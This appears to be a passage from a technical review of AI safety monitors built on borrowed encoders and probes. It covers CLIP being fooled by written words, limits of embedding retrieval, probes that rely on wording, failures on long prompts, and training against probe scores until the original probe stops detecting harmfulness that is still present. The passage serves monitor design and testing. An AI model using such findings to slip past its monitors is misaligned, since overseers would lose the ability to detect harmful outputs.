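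Some newer encoders are trained with a different objective from the start. SigLIP 2 combines image-text matching with self-distillation and the prediction of hidden parts of the image. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits these additions with improving object localisation and the features for individual parts of a picture. Such changes should help with CLIP-blind pairs, but a limited literature search found no scores on these pairs for SigLIP 2 or for any encoder released in 2026.

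These pairs show that a difference can be obvious to a person and large in one encoder's vectors, yet small in another's. CLIP's low scores on them don't show that DINOv2 is the better encoder for every monitor. A search for pairs that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP separates would favour CLIP, and might turn up photographs and cartoons of car crashes.

### Written words that override a picture

A borrowed encoder can also represent information that makes the monitor worse. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) open *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* with a photograph of a cat with the word "Goose" written across it, which CLIP labels as a goose. They attribute this to contrastive training on pictures and text from the web, which teaches the image encoder both to recognise objects and to read words. Reading helps match pictures to captions because a caption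 may repeat a word that appears in the picture. In a monitor, however, a harmless label could hide a dangerous object, or a poster warning about weapons could be mistaken for a weapon.

Liu and colleagues traced the reading to particular attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module, by training a feature dictionary for each head and looking for heads whose features depended on image patches with text. At test time, they shifted these heads' attention from the patches to the token that summarises the whole picture. Across five versions of CLIP and four sets of pictures with misleading words, object recognition improved by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most about 1%. The intervention did not retrain the encoder, so information about the object must have been available inside the network even when the written word determined the answer.

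### Many rules for one vector

Some monitors must apply many rules to the same stored vectors. A company might store one vector per conversation, then search the vectors for conversations that break a newly written rule. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on this kind of search.

Suppose there are n documents, each with a vector of length 1 and d dimensions. A search turns a query into another vector of length 1 and ranks the documents by dot product. Suppose also that for every possible set of k documents, some query scores each member of the set at least 2γ above every other document. Then

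C(n,k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n,k) is the number of possible sets of k documents. The proof compares the queries for different sets:

1. Take two different sets, S and T. Document i is in S but not T, and document j is in T but not S.
2. The query for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T does the reverse. Adding the two conditions gives (u_S − u_T)·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ, where u stands for a query and v for a document.
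3. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the two queries must be at least 2γ apart.
4. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d balls fit.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, retrieving every possible set of 100 of them takes at least 425 dimensions, and retrieving every possible set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Most web-scale search systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest encoders in research use about 4,096.

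A linear probe whose weight vector has length 1 is a query in this sense, so the theorem also limits how many properties such probes can detect with a clear margin. This limit matters much less for a monitor with one fixed rule, which needs only one good direction, than for one that lets users combine conditions freely. For example, a user might ask for conversations that mention a particular factory and a way into its network but not a planned security test.

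Weller and colleagues also found that real encoders fall far short of what their vectors' size allows. They wrote 50,000 short descriptions of people's tastes and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. The encoders struggled to place even 20% of the correct answers among their top 100 results. In a version with 46 descriptions, the best encoder's top two results included less than 60% of the correct answers. Vectors of 12 dimensions can solve this small version if an algorithm adjusts them directly to fit the answers. The encoders' full-size vectors had at least 1,024 dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone cannot explain their failure.

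Fine-tuning one encoder on similar examples hardly helped, so unfamiliar material is an unlikely explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that could read all 46 descriptions and the queries together, answered every query correctly. This suggests using vectors to narrow the search, then having a model read the rule and the conversation together to make the final decision.

### Scores that rest on wording

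A monitor can have a high AUC without detecting intent, because harmful and harmless examples often contain different words. Tsatsos tested this by training classifiers on only the text of each prompt. The best one counted sequences of three to five characters and had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on the new prompts from OR-Bench. The table shows how much higher the AUCs were for the probes on the base models.

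| Base model | Probe's lead in AUC on XSTest | Probe's lead in AUC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On XSTest, the probes clearly used information beyond the words themselves. On the new prompts, most of that advantage disappeared in two of the four models, and for Llama the difference could have been due to chance.

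The probes also raised many false alarms. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary requests, such as one for tips on staying healthy. A developer who measured false alarms only on ordinary requests would miss the problem.

Thresholds were even less reliable than rankings. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts on XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts on OR-Bench. When Tsatsos moved the probes to the distilled models without changing the default threshold, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts. An inherited probe can therefore keep its AUC and still raise many more false alarms, so a developer should recalibrate the threshold whenever the model changes.

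Tsatsos also describes a more negative result. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Simple word-count classifiers did as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data.

If a word counter performs as well as a probe, the test gives no evidence that the probe detects anything more than words, though it may. The word counter also takes less compute. Reliance on particular words can start with the training data. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes messages, particular words too often gave away the label. They had to change how they generated the messages and use a word-count classifier to filter out the ones with this problem.

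### Longer prompts and other changes in the input

Kramár and colleagues found that a change in the input can make a probe fail even when the encoder is the monitored model itself. Their cyber-attack probes read vectors from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The long test prompts contained large amounts of code, and those in the harmless set averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows each probe's errors. Every probe except the last was trained only on shorter inputs.

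| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens in a row | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, with training on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

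Averaging fails because the rest of the prompt dilutes the attack's scores. If 900 of 900,000 tokens belong to the attack, they have only 0.1% of the weight in a plain average. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a long harmless prompt is more likely to contain a token that misleads the probe. Short windows were a good compromise, and they avoided the 22-fold increase in training resources that came with long prompts.

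The short-window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed 14% and 21% respectively, but no monitor was best on every kind of input.

These failures occurred without a borrowed encoder. When a monitor that uses one fails on new inputs, its developer should therefore check how the classifier combines tokens and what data it was trained on before blaming the encoder's training objective.

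### When a probe's score enters training

A developer may also use a probe's score to train the model, for example by penalising answers that the probe classifies as harmful. The score then becomes part of the training objective, which may change the model's vectors.

A developer can use the score in training in two ways. Using it as a reward makes some answers more likely and others less likely, which changes the vectors only indirectly. The developer can also pass the gradient through the score, so that each step adjusts the weights to lower w·h directly. Training can then lower the score without removing the property, because the difference between harmful and harmless inputs may remain in other directions.

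In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether properties stayed readable after several kinds of training. They compared the original probe with a new linear probe and, in some cases, a nonlinear one. The table gives balanced accuracy for forbidden file access and AUC for the other properties, and guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

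| Property | How it entered training | Original probe | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a forbidden file | Gradient through the score | Fell from 0.98 to 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 | not reported |
| Opening a forbidden file | Score as a reward only | Fell from 0.98 to 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 | not reported |
| Harmful answers | Gradient through the score | Fell from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.02–0.04 above the linear probe |
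| Excessive agreement with the user | Penalty on using this property to choose answers | Fell from 0.98 to 0.93 | 1.00 | not reported |
| Land or water behind a bird | Removal of the linear difference at a middle layer | Fell to 0.44 | 0.59 | Above 0.98 |

In the language models, a new linear probe recovered almost everything the original one had lost. After 400 training steps with the gradient passing through the probe's score, the original harmfulness probe on one model had an AUC of only 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. When the original probe's score was used only as a reward, that probe kept an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86.

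The last row shows a different result, from the vision model DINOv2. Its training included a method that makes the average vectors for land and water backgrounds equal, so linear probes could barely tell them apart. A nonlinear probe could still distinguish them because the vectors varied in different directions for the two backgrounds. Linear probes worked again within two layers. With some other penalties at DINOv2's final layer, the nonlinear probe failed too. Fel and colleagues interpret this as the encoder no longer representing the background there.

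An earlier study, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), trained models by passing the gradient through the scores of probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. When the researchers kept the probes fixed, the probes soon stopped detecting harmfulness that was still present in the answers. In other runs, they updated the probes throughout training and then fitted new linear probes to the finished models. For harmfulness, the new probes had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two models before training. For dishonesty, they had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. Linear probes could still detect the property even after training against nonlinear probes.

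Both studies found that the original probe is the least reliable way to read the vectors after training on its score has changed them. A developer who trains on a probe's score should therefore fit a new probe afterwards and use it as the monitor. The evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, and Fel and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for the largest models.

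### An ordered test for a borrowed monitor

These results suggest a sequence of checks, in which each step narrows down the reason for a failure.

1. Collect matched pairs that differ only in the target property, such as XSTest's safe and unsafe questions with the same alarming words. Count how often the harmful member scores higher, and measure how far apart the two vectors are. Keep whole groups of similar pairs out of the probe's training data, as Tsatsos did, so that it cannot succeed by remembering their wording.
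2. Train a text-only classifier on the same examples and test it on the same pairs, then repeat the comparison on prompts from another source. If the borrowed monitor is no better, there is no reason yet to think that it detects more than wording. For an image monitor, a useful equivalent is a classifier that sees only the words written in the picture.
3. Fit a new probe to the current vectors. Its accuracy is a practical ceiling for an old probe of the same kind. If the new probe does much better than the old one, the property is readable and the old probe is out of date. If both do badly, try a nonlinear probe with enough labelled data to avoid overfitting.
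4. If new probes still fail, read an earlier layer, where a suppressed feature may survive, or the vectors at other positions.
5. Repeat the checks after every training stage, including those that seem unrelated to safety. Set the alarm threshold again each time, on inputs like those the monitor will meet in use.

Suppose the text-only classifier has an AUC of 0.70, the inherited probe 0.72 and a new probe at the same layer 0.74. Replacing the inherited probe would gain almost nothing. If a new probe at an earlier layer reaches 0.90, the developer should move the monitor to that layer. If no layer gives more than 0.75 even with a nonlinear probe, the developer probably needs another encoder, though more labelled examples might still help.

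For images, the vectors of individual patches are worth testing along with the single vector for the whole picture. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained feature dictionaries on patch vectors from CLIP's final layer, then shifted each picture by one patch and measured how far each feature's activity moved. Features that stayed in place mainly carried fine spatial detail, while those that moved carried information about the whole scene. A monitor that must find a small object may therefore do better with patch vectors than with the single vector.

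If a monitor ranks 80% of 100 independent pairs correctly, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so an apparent drop to 75% after a training stage could easily be chance. With 400 pairs, the standard error falls to 2 points. Adding examples from actual use can also improve the probe itself, and McKenzie and colleagues found a significant gain from as few as 32.

### Cost, independence and access

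A monitor with a separate encoder saves less computation than a probe usually does, because the encoder has to process every conversation itself. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes need about a million times less computation than language-model monitors, but only because the probes reuse the monitored model's vectors. Inherited probes and base-model dictionaries can also reuse those vectors, although a large dictionary takes more computation than a probe.

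A borrowed encoder can still use much less computation than a second large model. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so an encoder with 300 million parameters uses less than a two-hundredth of the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model. Many classifiers can also use the same vectors, and a company that encodes its documents for search may already have them.

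Another advantage of a separate encoder is that its vectors stay the same when developers update the monitored model. The classifier therefore does not go out of date for that reason, although the updated model may write different kinds of text. The classifier may also make different mistakes from a probe on the monitored model. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining a probe with a language-model classifier could beat either alone, even when the classifier was weaker. They did not test contrastive encoders, so a developer would have to check whether the same holds for them.

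This independence is a drawback when the property concerns the monitored model and not only its text. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in two identical conversations, once by mistake and once even though its internal vectors indicate the right answer. A text encoder gives both conversations the same vector, so the coincidence limit applies to every such case. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that scores job applications. An outside reader can see that a CV mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the score depends on it.

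A separate encoder is the only one of the three arrangements available to many users. Businesses that reach a model through an online service usually see only the text, as do outside auditors without special access. Their main alternative is a second language model that reads the conversation together with the rule. This costs more to run, but the second model can apply a new or complicated rule and does not have to rely on a single vector computed before anyone wrote the rule.
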